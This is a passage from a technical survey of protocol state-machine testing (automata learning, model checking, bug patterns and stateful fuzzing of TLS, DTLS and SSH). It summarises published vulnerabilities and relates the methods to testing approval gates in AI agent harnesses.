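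The JSSE flaw is the closest parallel to a lifecycle bypass, because the program carried on after a required step had been left out. The flaw was a transition between states. The flawed and repaired versions both have nine states, so a tester who only counted states would have missed it.

The learned model of OpenSSL 1.0.1j showed that the server accepted an extra ChangeCipherSpec after a successful handshake and then answered every message with "Bad record MAC". It had switched to the same keys in both directions, which TLS is designed to prevent. OpenSSL fixed this in version 1.0.1k. The model of the older 1.0.1g also showed a publicly known flaw, in which the server accepted a ChangeCipherSpec before the two sides had exchanged a secret. The server then computed the keys from public data alone, so an attacker could take over the session.

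De Ruiter later repeated the exercise on a larger scale. SIDN Labs' *Black box security analysis* (2019) reports models of 145 versions of OpenSSL and its offshoot LibreSSL. The OpenSSL servers had 15 different state machines, and several known vulnerabilities, including the early ChangeCipherSpec, could be detected in the older versions. A developer could use the method as a regression test by comparing each release's state machine with that of the previous release.

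### Starting from the correct sequences instead

In *A Messy State of the Union*, Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015) approached the same problem by writing a reference state machine by hand from the TLS standards and deriving faulty sequences from it. They did not learn a model of any program.

Let *V* be the set of all valid message sequences and their beginnings. A sequence σ followed by a message *m* is "deviant" if σ is in *V* but σ;*m* is not, so everything is correct up to the last message. A correct program should accept σ and then reject *m*. There are too many deviant sequences to try them all, so the researchers chose some by three rules:

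- **Skip** leaves out a required message and sends the one after it.
- **Hop** starts one valid handshake and continues with a message from another.
- **Repeat** sends an earlier message again where it does not belong.

They built a tool, FlexTLS, on top of miTLS to send these sequences. It filled in plausible values wherever a skipped message should have supplied them. If the program did not reject the last message, the tool flagged the sequence, and a person read the source code to find out why. The table gives the number of sequences flagged and the number sent.

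| Library | Client | Server |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL 1.0.1j | 3 of 83 | 6 of 94 |
| GnuTLS 3.3.9 | 0 of 83 | 2 of 94 |
| SecureTransport (Apple) | 3 of 83 | – |
| NSS 3.17 (Mozilla) | 9 of 83 | – |
| Java 1.8.0_25 | 6 of 71 | 46 of 94 |
| Mono 3.10.0 | 32 of 35 | 34 of 38 |
| CyaSSL 3.2.0 | 19 of 41 | 20 of 47 |

The worst flaws let an attacker impersonate any server to a Java or CyaSSL client, because these clients continued even if the server skipped the messages that prove its identity. Java's client gave each message type a number and checked only that the numbers kept rising. This let a server leave out optional messages, but also required ones. Mono and CyaSSL servers also let a client present someone else's certificate and skip the message proving that it owned the matching private key.

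The best-known result, FREAK, came from the Hop rule. Until 2000, United States export rules required some products to use deliberately weak encryption, and many TLS libraries still contained the code for it. In the export version of the RSA handshake, the server sends a short, weak key in a ServerKeyExchange message. The ordinary RSA handshake has no such message, but OpenSSL, SecureTransport and Mono clients accepted one anyway and replaced the server's strong key with the weak one. In the 2017 version of their paper, Beurdouche and colleagues report that more than a quarter of HTTPS servers still supported the export method, and that researchers could break the weak keys of prominent sites within hours. Most mobile browsers and most desktop browsers were vulnerable.

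Beurdouche and colleagues trace such flaws to the way programmers combine handshakes. Suppose one handshake requires message A and then B, and another requires C and then D. A programmer who reuses code may write a program that accepts A or C, followed by B or D. The program handles both handshakes, but it also accepts A followed by D, a sequence nobody designed or analysed. A harness whose permission modes share code could have the same flaw.

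### What each approach found and missed

The two groups independently found that JSSE accepted a handshake without ChangeCipherSpec. Their other results differ, partly because they tested different things. De Ruiter and Poll found the GnuTLS heartbeat flaw, but Beurdouche and colleagues sent no heartbeats and tested version 3.3.9, which already had the fix. The learned models also showed that OpenSSL reused keys after the handshake, which is not among the flaws Beurdouche and colleagues list.

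De Ruiter and Poll missed FREAK. Their learner sent ServerKeyExchange messages to clients, but their mapper did not support the export methods and so could not build the weak version of the message. The results for NSS show a similar gap. De Ruiter and Poll found its server "pretty clean", while Beurdouche and colleagues found that its client accepted nine deviant message sequences.

Beurdouche and colleagues derived their test sequences from a reference state machine and sent only 94 to the OpenSSL 1.0.1j server, compared with about 3,000 queries and tests for the learned model. Each flagged sequence also pointed to a particular mistake, which made it easier to interpret. They had tried random sequences too, but interpreting the results took too long. But they needed to have a reference state machine first, and they left out closed-source libraries because they relied on reading the code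 to interpret errors.

Learning a state machine delays the need for a reference but doesn't remove it, because someone must still judge the finished model. A harness tester has no published standard to judge against, and must do that work with or without learning.

Neither approach finds every kind of TLS flaw. De Ruiter and Poll note that theirs would have missed Heartbleed, a bug in how OpenSSL read a single message, and would also miss a backdoor that opens only after the same message arrives 100 times.

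### Windows and TLS 1.3

Automata learning works on closed-source software. In *Identification of Bugs and Vulnerabilities in TLS Implementation for Windows Operating System*, Yadav and Sadhukhan (2019) extended de Ruiter and Poll's tool and learned six models of SChannel, the TLS library built into Windows. Three models covered clients, from Windows 7 to Windows 10, and three covered servers, from Windows Server 2008 to 2016.

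Three of the six models had an extra state in which the program ignored every message without closing the connection. All six had states that silently ignored certain messages, and some had roundabout routes into the normal handshake. Yadav and Sadhukhan warn that an attacker might tie up a server by holding many such connections open, but do not demonstrate an attack. They say several of the roundabout routes are not security vulnerabilities, because no route skips authentication or key exchange. The model of Windows Server 2016 was the simplest, which suggests the implementation had improved.

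Skipped checks reappeared in TLS 1.3, the newest version of the protocol, which has a simpler handshake. *State Machine Issues in Network Stacks and Application to SSH* (Levillain, 2025) describes CVE-2020-24613, a flaw in the wolfSSL client. The client accepted connections without CertificateVerify, the signed message that proves the server's identity, which let an attacker impersonate any server. Beurdouche and colleagues had tested the same library years earlier, as CyaSSL, and it had left out an identity check then too. In *Analyse de l'implémentation d'un client TLS 1.3 en utilisant l'algorithme L∗*, Rasoamanana and Levillain learned the client's state machine, reproduced this flaw and another known one, and found a new bug in all versions up to 4.6.0.

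### Learning servers over the Internet

In all of these studies, the researchers ran the software on their own machines, where they could restart it, adjust the waiting times and read the logs. Maehren, Erinola and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Internet-Based State Learning of TLS State Machines*, tried to learn the state machines of servers run by other people. They chose 7,337 domains whose owners invite security research through bug bounty programmes.

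The main obstacle was that the same query could get different replies from run to run. Network delays varied, and some domains spread their traffic over several machines whose different software could implement different state machines. When a reply contradicted an earlier one, the tool repeated the query seven times, kept the most common answer and restarted the learning algorithm with the corrected record. To avoid overloading the servers, it used one connection at a time and paused for at least 1.5 seconds after each.

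To save time, Maehren and colleagues extended the closed-connection rule to other situations where an input could not produce new information, such as an attempt to resume a session before one existed. They also stored all earlier replies and stopped waiting once a known reply had arrived. In a local trial on OpenSSL 3.4.0 with their smallest alphabet, these measures reduced the number of connections from 140,707 to 2,447 and the time from over six hours to under six minutes.

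The savings made much larger alphabets possible. The final models used 40 to 60 inputs, compared with de Ruiter and Poll's eight to twelve, and had up to 39 states. The tool started with a small alphabet for each server and added inputs in stages. It then compared the finished model with a list of valid handshakes and reported any departures automatically.

Learning finished for 1,285 domains, or 22% of those that supported TLS on the usual port, and another 19 gave usable partial results. Most of the others exceeded the time limits, which were 24 hours for the smallest alphabet and 72 hours for the next. Servers gave many more contradictory replies in the failed attempts, which suggests that unpredictable behaviour was a main cause of failure. The findings therefore describe the more predictable servers of organisations that already invite testing, and other servers may be worse.

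The most serious finding concerned 11 domains running Citrix NetScaler, a product that handles incoming connections for other servers. They accepted two ClientHello messages and acted on both, but left the first out of the final hash. An attacker could therefore influence the connection without the client detecting it from the hash. Two other domains responded differently to two kinds of faulty encrypted message, which an attacker can use to decrypt data. Maehren and colleagues say no one had found this type of flaw by state machine learning before.

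Session resumption, in which a client picks up an earlier session on a new connection, made learning much slower. After one complete handshake, closing the connection no longer returned the server to its starting state, because the server had stored a session that the client could resume. Most of the normal states appeared twice in the model, once with a stored session and once without. Harnesses also save sessions, so their models are likely to grow in the same way.

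### How many surplus states were exploitable?

De Ruiter and Poll argue that every superfluous state or transition in a security protocol deserves closer inspection, and that developers should remove it. All three of their new flaws showed up as superfluous behaviour, but so did several oddities that they found no way to exploit. The mbed TLS server tolerated stray messages in some circumstances, NSS had one more state than expected, and OpenSSL 1.0.2 had an extra state that led only to closed connections.

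Beurdouche and colleagues flagged 180 of the 846 sequences in the table above, counting each library's client and server separately. From these results they developed ten practical attacks, including eight in which the attacker impersonates a client or a server. These totals don't show what share of the flags are dangerous, because one mistake can cause many flags and some attacks combine several mistakes. The number of flags is also a poor guide to severity. Java's client had six flags and accepted any impostor, while the researchers demonstrated no attack based on the 46 flags for its server.

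In the Internet study, 465 of the 1,304 domains ignored messages they should have rejected, and 33 left the valid sequence without reporting an error. Only 13 domains, or 1%, had a confirmed vulnerability. Some of the surplus states came from a bug in the researchers' mapper, not from the servers. The bug added redundant states to 43 of the models.

Most surplus behaviour in TLS has turned out to be harmless, or at least nobody has found a way to exploit it. The advice to remove it all still makes sense for TLS, because proving that a behaviour is harmless takes more work than deleting it, and a strict server can close the connection after any unexpected message. A harness cannot end the session every time a user cancels or changes their mind, so it will have many legitimate states that look untidy in a diagram. De Ruiter and Poll's narrower check for extra paths to application data applies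 better to harnesses, where the equivalent is to look for side effects that occur without a required approval.

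## How is a security flaw recognised in a learned model of SSH or DTLS?

A learned model shows only what a program does, so recognising a flaw also requires knowing what the program should do. De Ruiter and Poll could find flaws in their TLS models by reading them, because the models had at most 16 states. Models of SSH and DTLS, a relative of TLS, are often several times larger. Researchers have therefore tried three other methods: comparing a model with models of other programs, checking it against requirements written in logic, and matching it against a catalogue of known kinds of bug.

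### Reading the model by eye

DTLS adapts TLS to run over UDP, which can lose messages or deliver them out of order. A DTLS server can't treat every unexpected message as an error, because the message may just be late, so most servers carry on. Some let a handshake restart in the middle and finish normally. In this respect, DTLS resembles an agent harness more than TLS does.

Fiterău-Broştean, Jonsson and colleagues (2020), in *Analysis of DTLS Implementations Using Protocol State Fuzzing*, learned models of thirteen DTLS servers. They built their mapper on TLS-Attacker, an open-source tool that can send TLS messages in any order. They repeated the learning for different key exchange methods, and for servers that did not request a client certificate, requested one, or required one. Where learning finished, the models had between 10 and 66 states, averaging 25, compared with nine for the TLS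 models. Learning never finished for JSSE, Java's library, so the researchers examined the last, incomplete hypothesis.

A search for unexpected or superfluous states and transitions in learned models of DTLS implementations found four serious vulnerabilities. The worst was in JSSE, where a client that sent its messages out of order could complete the handshake without proving that it held the private key for its certificate. The flaw also affected JSSE's ordinary TLS library, which web sites often use for smart-card logins. Paderborn University's *Our paper on Analysis of DTLS Implementations Using Protocol State Fuzzing* lists it as CVE-2020-2655. Several of the JSSE bugs appeared only when the server required a certificate, so a tester who had learned models of only the other configurations would have missed them.

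The most serious bugs were in the programs with the largest models. When the developers of Scandium, a DTLS library for small connected devices, fixed the bugs, its model shrank from 45 states to 17 in one configuration. A large model is therefore a reason to look closely for bugs, although the earlier JSSE flaw in TLS had not added any states.

GnuTLS was unusually hard to test for its size. It ignores most unexpected messages without replying, so its states are hard to tell apart from outside. One 16-state GnuTLS model took 87,809 tests, while OpenSSL's 19-state model took 41,638 in the same certificate setting. A harness that silently drops events would be hard to test for the same reason.

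A person reading a model also has to work out whether an oddity comes from the program or from the mapper. *The Closer You Look, The More You Learn* (McMahon Stone, Thomas and colleagues, 2021) argues that inputs and outputs alone can't show which, so an expert has to examine both the program and the mapper. It points out that two of de Ruiter and Poll's OpenSSL models were inaccurate because the mapper and the server made different assumptions.

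### Comparing implementations

A computer can compare the learned models of two programs and list the input sequences to which they reply differently, without anyone having to write requirements first. *Automata-Based Automated Detection of State Machine Bugs in Protocol Implementations* (Fiterău-Broştean, Jonsson and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier work that did this for TCP, QUIC, the messaging protocol MQTT and 4G phones.

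The method can't find a flaw that all the programs share, and someone still has to judge each difference, since a standard often allows more than one behaviour. Judging the differences would be a severe problem for agent harnesses, because most differences between them are design choices. Comparing successive versions of one harness would avoid much of this problem, but it would miss any flaw present since the first version.

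### One requirement in words and in logic

SSH handles keys, logins and services in three separate layers. The last of these opens channels, through which the user reaches services such as a command line. Fiterău-Broştean, Lenaerts and colleagues (2017), in *Model Learning and Model Checking of SSH Implementations*, wrote down what a secure server must do. One of their requirements is that no channel opens before the user has logged in successfully. They expressed it in linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation for statements about sequences of events. With shortened names, the formula is:

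**G** ( *open* → ( ¬*failure* **S** *success* ) )

Here *open* means that the server has just opened a channel, and *success* and *failure* are its replies to a login attempt. **G** means "at every step". *p* **S** *q*, or "*p* since *q*", is true if *q* happened at this step or an earlier one and *p* has held at every step after that. So whenever a channel opens, a login must have succeeded and none may have failed since.

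| Server's replies, in order | Requirement |
|---|---|
| success, open | met |
| success, open, open | met, because one login covers both channels |
| open | broken |
| failure, open | broken |
| success, failure, open | broken |

A model has infinitely many runs because a client can repeat messages indefinitely. A model checker covers them all by exploring the model's finite set of states. If the formula fails, the checker returns a run that violates it. Testers must then replay that run on the real server, because the model may be wrong.

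The SSH formula would not suit every approval gate, because an approval may cover only one tool call, whereas a login properly covers many channels. If a tester copied the formula and required only an earlier approval with no refusal since, the faulty gate from the first section would pass, because the user approved the first call and then cancelled it while it was running, but never refused anything. That gate needs a stricter requirement that the tool start only in direct reply to an approval.

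### Three SSH servers and eleven requirements

Fiterău-Broştean and colleagues tested the servers below. Their mapper was a modified version of Paramiko, an SSH implementation in Python.

| Server | States | Output queries | Tests of the final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSH 6.9p1-2 | 31 | 19,836 | 76,418 |
| Bitvise 7.23 | 65 | 24,996 | 58,423 |
| DropBear v2014.65 | 29 | 8,357 | 64,478 |

Each experiment took several days. To save time, the researchers used a smaller input alphabet for Bitvise and DropBear that left out password logins, because each login took two to three seconds to answer.

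The study checked eleven requirements taken from the SSH standards: two on security, two on renewing keys during a session, and seven on correct replies. All three servers met both security requirements, and their violations of the other requirements were minor. For example, after a successful login, OpenSSH and Bitvise replied "unimplemented" to further login attempts, which the standard recommends ignoring.

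The researchers had to interpret the standard in places to turn it into formulas. For example, the standard describes how a server accepts or rejects a service request, but they could not tell whether it allowed any other response, so they assumed that it did not.

Renewing the keys should leave the server in the same state as before. LTL cannot express that two states are equivalent, so the researchers wrote a script to compare them. Key renewal also accounted for many of the states, because each state that allowed it needed two more for the intermediate steps. After the first renewal, OpenSSH replied differently to some misplaced messages. Similarly, pausing and resuming a harness should normally leave the permissions unchanged.

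### The libssh bypass

In October 2018, the libssh project, which maintains a library for building SSH clients and servers, released versions 0.7.6 and 0.8.4 to fix CVE-2018-10933, a flaw that let clients bypass the login requirement. Instead of a login request, a client could send the message that announces a successful login, which only a server should send. The server then treated the client as logged in without receiving any credentials.

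The flaw affected libssh from version 0.6 onwards. In *Technical Advisory*, Winter-Smith (2018) rated it critical and traced it to the state machine in the library's server code. Marcus (2018), relaying the announcement, noted that programs using libssh only as a client, which is the usual case, were safe.

The release note credits this discovery to Peter Winter-Smith of the security company NCC Group, not to automata learning, and does not describe his method. The 2017 study did not test libssh, and it would have missed the flaw if it had. To keep the alphabet small, the researchers had removed every message that a client is not supposed to send, including the server's acceptance of a login. The learner would never have sent that message, which triggers the flaw, and the model checker would have found that the resulting model met the login requirement.

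### Matching a model against known kinds of bug

A bug pattern is a small automaton that follows the messages of a session and reaches a final state, "bug", if a particular mistake occurs. In their 2023 work, Fiterău-Broştean and colleagues give the example of a DTLS server that insists on a client certificate. The pattern has three states:

- **Start.** When the server asks for a certificate, the pattern moves to "requested".
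- **Requested.** If the client sends a certificate, the pattern stops without an alarm. If the handshake restarts, it returns to "start". If the server moves to complete the handshake, it goes to "bug".
- **Bug.** The server has skipped the check.

To apply a pattern, the tool runs it alongside the learned model and tracks the state of each. Any sequence of messages that takes the pattern to its "bug" state is a candidate. The tool then replays each candidate on the real program and reports a bug only if the program behaves as the model predicted. The model doesn't need to be complete or accurate, because the replay filters out false alarms.

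The first test of the tool used the DTLS servers from 2020. It found all 22 bugs and vulnerabilities that earlier researchers had reported, plus seven more in the same versions. Two of the seven were of a kind those researchers had already spotted by eye in another server. JSSE 12.0.2 matched the patterns for both a missing certificate and a missing proof of ownership, while the later version 16.0.1 matched none.

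Nobody had learned models of DTLS clients before. In 16 client versions, the tool found two new vulnerabilities and 64 other new bugs. The models of OpenSSL's client had 387 states, far too many for a person to read, but checking all 16 client patterns took less than a minute for each program. In newer versions of the three SSH servers, the tool found eleven bugs, four of them new, but none of the servers let in a client that had not logged in.

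The replay mattered because learning often did not finish. After up to a day of learning, models of one OpenSSL client contained two bugs that the tool could not reproduce, and both had disappeared from the model after two days. But a failed replay doesn't prove that a bug is absent. The tool failed to reproduce one bug in Scandium's server only because the mapper sent the wrong final hash, and the bug appeared once the researchers corrected the hash by hand.

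Reusing an old model can also save time. The researchers learned a model of JSSE 11.0.1 and used it to test the next eight releases. They confirmed as many bugs in each release as with a fresh model, though sometimes with more tests (22 instead of six for version 11.0.6). Reuse could help with harnesses, which change too often for every release to be learned from scratch, but it may miss bugs that a new release introduces.

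### Checking while the model is still growing

Each of these studies learned a model first and judged it afterwards. In 1999 Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis had proposed checking the requirements during learning, a method they called black-box checking. It works in a loop:

1. The learner builds a hypothesis from the replies so far.
2. A model checker tests the hypothesis against the requirements.
3. If the hypothesis breaks a requirement, the tester runs the offending sequence on the program. If the program behaves as predicted, the tester has found a bug. If not, the hypothesis is wrong, and the sequence becomes a counterexample for the learner.
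4. If the hypothesis meets every requirement, conformance testing looks for a counterexample in the usual way, and the loop starts again.

In the file server example, no read may return the file between a logout and the next login. The first hypothesis, which has two states, meets this requirement, so conformance testing still has to find the four-step counterexample. The three-state hypothesis that follows violates the requirement. Once one replay confirms the flaw, the tester can stop instead of looking for a fourth state.

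Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection*, tested black-box checking on 77 models from earlier research, covering SSH, DTLS and Bluetooth implementations and industrial controllers. Where the full model could be learned, black-box checking found a violation with an average of 3.4% of the queries needed to learn the model first. Most of the reduction came from conformance testing, where it needed 1.9% of the conformance-testing queries, compared with 27.2% of the learning queries.

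The method also worked on systems too large to learn completely. For OpenSSL's 387-state DTLS client, hypotheses averaging 17 states were enough to find all nine violated requirements. For one controller with 3,966 states, 29 states were enough to find all five violated requirements. The method found 94% of the violations across the thirty controllers, which came from a 2019 software-verification contest.

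Pellen and colleagues also tried a tester that worked from the requirements alone, without learning a model. On a smaller set of systems, it missed about 30% of the violations that black-box checking found in every run, even though it was allowed ten times as many test cases. A requirement such as "no channel before login" describes only two or three situations, so it gives a tester little help in reaching the program's deeper states.

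The researchers simulated each program from its learned model, so slow or unpredictable replies did not affect the results. In most of the experiments, they counted the work of full learning only until the hypothesis was correct. A tester of a real program cannot know when that happens, so the method may save more work in practice. If a program meets all its requirements, the method saves no work, because the loop runs to the end like ordinary learning. The SSH experiments based on LTL left out the login requirement shown above because the software did not support "since".

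### Requirements without a standard

An automatic check can find a flaw only if someone has written the requirement that the flaw violates. For SSH and DTLS, most requirements came from the published standards, but Fiterău-Broştean and colleagues also name earlier bug reports and common sense as sources. Common sense was enough to recognise the libssh flaw, since no SSH server should open a channel for someone who has not logged in.

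They also describe a method that starts without patterns for specific bugs, which they used for DTLS clients. They wrote one general pattern that flags any departure from the allowed order of messages. Whenever it found a bug, they added a specific pattern for that kind of mistake. On one Scandium client, the general pattern alone took 26,965 tests and half a day to confirm seven bugs, while the specific patterns took seven tests and less than 30 seconds. The allowed order came from the DTLS standard, but a harness tester would have to get the equivalent order from the vendor's documentation or the developers.

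Developers may also disagree with a requirement. The tool flagged Dropbear's SSH server for letting a client log in without first requesting the login service, a step in the normal SSH sequence. Dropbear's lead developer explained that this was deliberate, because the request makes no difference to the session. Patterns can also be wrong. The researchers' first versions were often slightly inaccurate, and the DTLS server patterns had to allow for restarted handshakes to avoid false alarms.

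Common sense is enough to identify the simplest requirements for a harness, such as that a command needing approval must not run without it, but not to decide whether an approval should remain valid after a turn is cancelled or a session is resumed. Unless the developers have specified this in writing, a tester who finds that an old approval still works will have to ask them whether they intended it.

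## What does state-aware fuzzing add to learning?

Fuzzers send a program huge numbers of altered inputs and watch for crashes. A crash is a fault in any program, so the tester doesn't have to write requirements first. *InterceptFuzz* (Siroš, Singelée and Preneel, 2026) reports that Google's OSS-Fuzz service, which runs fuzzers continuously on open-source software, has helped to find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities. State-aware fuzzers also track the program's state, as a learner does. But a harness that skips a permission check keeps running normally, so a fuzzer that only looks for crashes would not report the fault.

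### The loop of a coverage-guided fuzzer

Many fuzzers descend from AFL, a tool from 2013 that measures which parts of a program's code each input reaches. The tester first compiles the program with small probes that record this coverage. The fuzzer then repeats four steps:

1. It picks an input from a collection that starts with a few valid examples.
2. It alters the input, for example by flipping bits or joining pieces of two inputs.
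3. It runs the program on the result.
4. It saves any input that causes a crash. If the input reached new code, it joins the collection. Otherwise, the fuzzer discards it.

This works well for a program that reads one file and exits, but poorly for a server that expects a sequence of messages. An FTP server, for example, creates a folder only after the client has sent a user name and password. AFL restarts the program after every input, so a "create folder" message sent alone always arrives before anyone has logged in. *Is Stateful Fuzzing Really Challenging?* (Daniele, 2024) adds that such fuzzers cannot reorder messages, concentrate on a particular state or use the server's replies as a guide. A tester can pack a whole session into one file, but *AFLNet Five Years Later* (Meng, Pham and colleagues, 2024) points out that the fuzzer then treats all the messages alike and wastes effort on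 the early ones.

Code coverage is also a poor measure of the order of events. *Stateful Greybox Fuzzing* (Ba, Böhme and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from the web server H2O, which must receive a request's header before its data. Either order can run the same two pieces of handling code, but only the correct order leaves the server ready to process the data. A fuzzer that compares only coverage may fail to distinguish the two orders.

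The imaginary approval gate from the first section has the same problem. Ordinary sessions already run the code for proposing, approving, cancelling and starting a tool, so the faulty sequence runs no new code. A plain fuzzer would probably discard it.

### Estimating the current state

AFLNet, released in 2020, was the first fuzzer to use both code coverage and state coverage. It starts from recorded sessions and treats the status code in each reply as the server's state. In FTP, for example, 331 means the server needs a password and 230 means the user has logged in. AFLNet chooses a state, finds a session that reaches it, and alters only some of the messages that follow. It can change their bytes or insert, drop and repeat whole messages. It keeps any altered session that reaches new code, a new state or a new transition.

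On the media server Live555, AFLNet found a direct route from the initial state to the playing state, which the protocol does not specify. It saved that session and altered it until the changes exposed a critical vulnerability, CVE-2019-7314. If the route had never led to a crash, a person would have had to notice it in AFLNet's state model.

Status codes often describe the last request better than the server's state. *StateAFL* (Natella, 2021) notes that a web server may send the same code after a request that only reads a page and one that changes stored data, and that TLS has no status codes. StateAFL therefore identifies states from the server's memory. After each exchange, it copies the data that outlasts a single request, such as the login status, and reduces it to a fuzzy hash, a short fingerprint designed to tolerate small differences. It treats each distinct fingerprint as a state.

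Other fuzzers look for the variables in which programmers store the state. Ba and colleagues' tool, SGFuzz, tracks enumerated variables, which can hold only values from a fixed list of names such as INIT and READY. All 50 of the widely used protocol programs they examined stored their states as named constants, and 44 used enumerated variables. SGFuzz keeps any input that produces a new sequence of values, and it found 12 new bugs. Enumerated variables don't always hold protocol states, though. In H2O, only 22 of 43 did, and the rest held settings or error codes.

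NSFuzz looks for variables that a server both reads and changes in its main message loop, and lets the user correct the selection. *APFuzz* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) combines both searches, then monitors the candidate variables during a 30-minute trial and favours those that take between three and nine values.

These rules could miss the fault in the imaginary gate, where the leftover state is a single yes-or-no variable. SGFuzz would ignore the variable unless the programmer had declared it as an enumerated type, and APFuzz would probably filter it out because it has only two values. StateAFL's fuzzy hash might not detect such a small change. NSFuzz could find the variable if the harness had a similar message loop.

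### Four states or twenty-four?

Wang and colleagues ran six fuzzers on the same FTP server, LightFTP. Besides the tools above, they tested HNPFuzzer, a faster version of AFLNet, and ChatAFL, which adds a language model to AFLNet. The table gives averages from five 24-hour runs. The last column compares each tool with AFLNet by the number of code branches reached.

| Tool | What counts as a state | States | Transitions | Branches reached |
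|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFLNet | Reply code | 23.8 | 184.0 | – |
| ChatAFL | Reply code | 24.2 | 259.8 | +8.5% |
| HNPFuzzer | Reply code | 22.6 | 252.8 | +0.8% |
| StateAFL | Fingerprint of memory | 8.4 | 17.4 | −19.6% |
| NSFuzz | Program variables | 4.0 | 8.0 | +8.8% |
| APFuzz | Program variables | 4.0 | 8.0 | +7.6% |

The tools that use reply codes report about six times as many states as those that use program variables, partly because a server can send many different codes without changing state. NSFuzz reported 4 states and ChatAFL 24, but they reached almost the same amount of code, so the number of states is a poor measure of how thoroughly a fuzzer has tested a program. The ranking of tools by number of states also changes between programs. On another FTP server, Pure-FTPd, APFuzz reported 74 states, AFLNet 29 and NSFuzz 6.

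Automata learning tells states apart only by the outputs that can follow them, so two learners that use the same inputs and mapper should produce the same smallest state machine. Fuzzers have no common measure of the states they reach. Daniele notes that measuring state coverage requires the program's actual state model, which testers seldom have, and that the standard benchmark compares fuzzers only by code coverage.

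Tracking states doesn't always improve the results. Siroš and colleagues compared an adapted version of AFLNet with a simple method that packs a whole session into one input for an ordinary fuzzer. On two of three targets, the simple method reached more code in every trial. Their tool, InterceptFuzz, did better than both on those targets. It replays a recorded series of messages unchanged to reach a chosen state, then sends an altered one. This works only if the program behaves the same way each time. The trials exposed seven new kinds of crash in OpenThread, a networking program for home devices, and its developers have fixed them. The simple method found the same crashes, though some less often.

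### Learning from messages and memory together

McMahon Stone and colleagues built StateInspector, a learner that also reads the program's memory. The tool first runs a normal session and many variations of it, copying the memory whenever the program receives or sends a message. It then looks for locations that always hold the same value after the same inputs but change during a session, since these probably store the state. StateInspector reads these locations during later queries, so it can recognise a state as soon as the program reaches it, whereas a black-box learner has to send further inputs to tell that state from the others.

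A program's memory can also change while its state stays the same, for example when it counts messages. If two states give the same replies but differ in memory, StateInspector traces the program's instructions. It keeps the states separate if the differing value influences a decision that changes a memory location known to hold state, and otherwise merges them.

McMahon Stone and colleagues compared StateInspector with a black-box learner on several TLS servers. For OpenSSL 1.0.1g with a large input alphabet, StateInspector needed 2,454 queries and about four hours, compared with 20,898 queries and 21 hours for the black-box learner. The difference was greater for RSA BSAFE for C, the server that had needed so many tests in de Ruiter and Poll's study. After an error, this server stops reading messages without closing the connection in a way the other side can detect. StateInspector detected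 that the server had stopped reading and finished in six minutes with 128 queries. The black-box learner had sent over 200,000 queries when the researchers stopped it after three days.

StateInspector also found a backdoor planted in OpenSSL as a test, which let a client skip authentication after five unexpected messages. It found the backdoor in under two hours, while the black-box learner had not found it after three days. StateInspector also found a real flaw in the Wi-Fi program IWD, which did not change state after the last handshake message. An attacker could therefore replay that message and make IWD reinstall an old key. The developers have fixed this.

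StateInspector doesn't need source code, but the tester must be able to read the running program's memory. It can also miss state stored in memory that did not change during the first sessions. Counters remain a problem if the program bases decisions on them. One Wi-Fi program checked a message counter that kept rising, so its state machine was infinite and neither learner could finish.

StateInspector could in principle detect the imaginary gate's leftover approval in memory right after the cancellation, before the next proposal triggers the fault.

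### Looking for logical faults

A fuzzer's oracle is the part that decides whether a run has revealed a bug. The simplest oracle looks for crashes, often with extra checks that stop the program when it misuses memory. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Survey of Protocol Fuzzing* that testing properties such as authentication may require a specialised oracle and even a redesigned fuzzer.

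Puffin, which Ammann and colleagues built for TLS, has such an oracle. It follows the Dolev–Yao model, in which an attacker controls the network and can intercept, change and reorder messages. Puffin represents each message symbolically, such as "this data encrypted with this key". It can therefore skip, repeat or swap messages, or replace one part of a message with another, and still produce messages that the program can read. A mapper turns the symbolic messages into bytes.

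A tester adds code to the TLS program to report internal data, such as its keys and the certificate it accepted. Puffin's oracle checks these reports against a list of security properties. For example, if the program required authentication and completed the handshake, the certificate it accepted must belong to the other side. Puffin can therefore detect a violation even when the program doesn't crash.

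In *Extending Puffin and Dolev-Yao Based Fuzzing to MbedTLS*, Lenaerts (2026) tested the fuzzer Puffin by planting faults in the TLS library MbedTLS. Puffin found all the memory faults, though one required an extra memory checker. It found only one of the five purely logical faults. For two others it reported false alarms, flagging correct behaviour before it reached the fault. The last two copied flaws that Puffin had earlier found in another library, wolfSSL, and let a client skip authentication. Puffin found neither in about three million test sessions each.

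Lenaerts attributes these failures mainly to the oracle, which sometimes mixed up reports from separate sessions and relied on too simple a rule for choosing encryption methods. Longer runs might also have found the authentication faults. The misses matter for harnesses because a skipped authentication step resembles a skipped approval, and Puffin missed it even with access to the program's internal data and a list of properties to check.

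An oracle can also come from a written specification. *Language-Based Protocol Testing* (Liggesmeyer, Zamudio Amaya and Zeller, 2025) describes a notation that defines the messages each side may send, their order and the relations between them. For example, one rule for e-mail servers requires a greeting to repeat the name the client gave. The same specification is used to generate the test messages and check the replies, so the tests can detect wrong answers as well as crashes, but someone still has to write the specification.

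### What language models have added

Since 2024, researchers have used language models mainly to produce better test messages. ChatAFL uses ChatGPT to describe the structure of a protocol's messages, to write more example sessions, and to suggest new messages when the fuzzer stops making progress. It only handles text-based protocols. In Wang and colleagues' 2026 comparison, ChatAFL reached 2.1% fewer code branches than AFLNet on average across eight servers, with results ranging from 11.6% more to 24.2% fewer.

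APFuzz uses a language model to divide binary messages into fields, which it can then alter separately. The model identified 67% of the fields in DNS messages exactly, but only 18% in SSH messages. APFuzz still reached 10.0% more branches than AFLNet on average across 13 servers. NSFuzz reached 8.6% more than AFLNet without a language model, so most of APFuzz's improvement may have come from other parts of its design. Across three of the servers, APFuzz found 13 distinct crashes, compared with 12 for NSFuzz and eight for AFLNet. All the crashes that Wang and colleagues list were memory errors.

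A language model can also supply the state machine. *Unleashing the Power of LLM to Infer State Machine from the Protocol* (2024) describes ProtocolGPT, which infers a state machine from a program's source code and passes it to AFLNet. AFLNet then reached 22% to 32% more code than it did with state machines from four other methods, but it could not test encrypted protocols beyond the key exchange.

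In *LLM-Assisted Model-Based Fuzzing of Protocol Implementations*, Huang, Wang and Zhou (2025) had a language model write a short program that generates message sequences, and revise it based on the test results. This used fewer tokens than ChatAFL, because one generator can produce many sequences without calling the model again. The method found 12 potential bugs in three protocol implementations.

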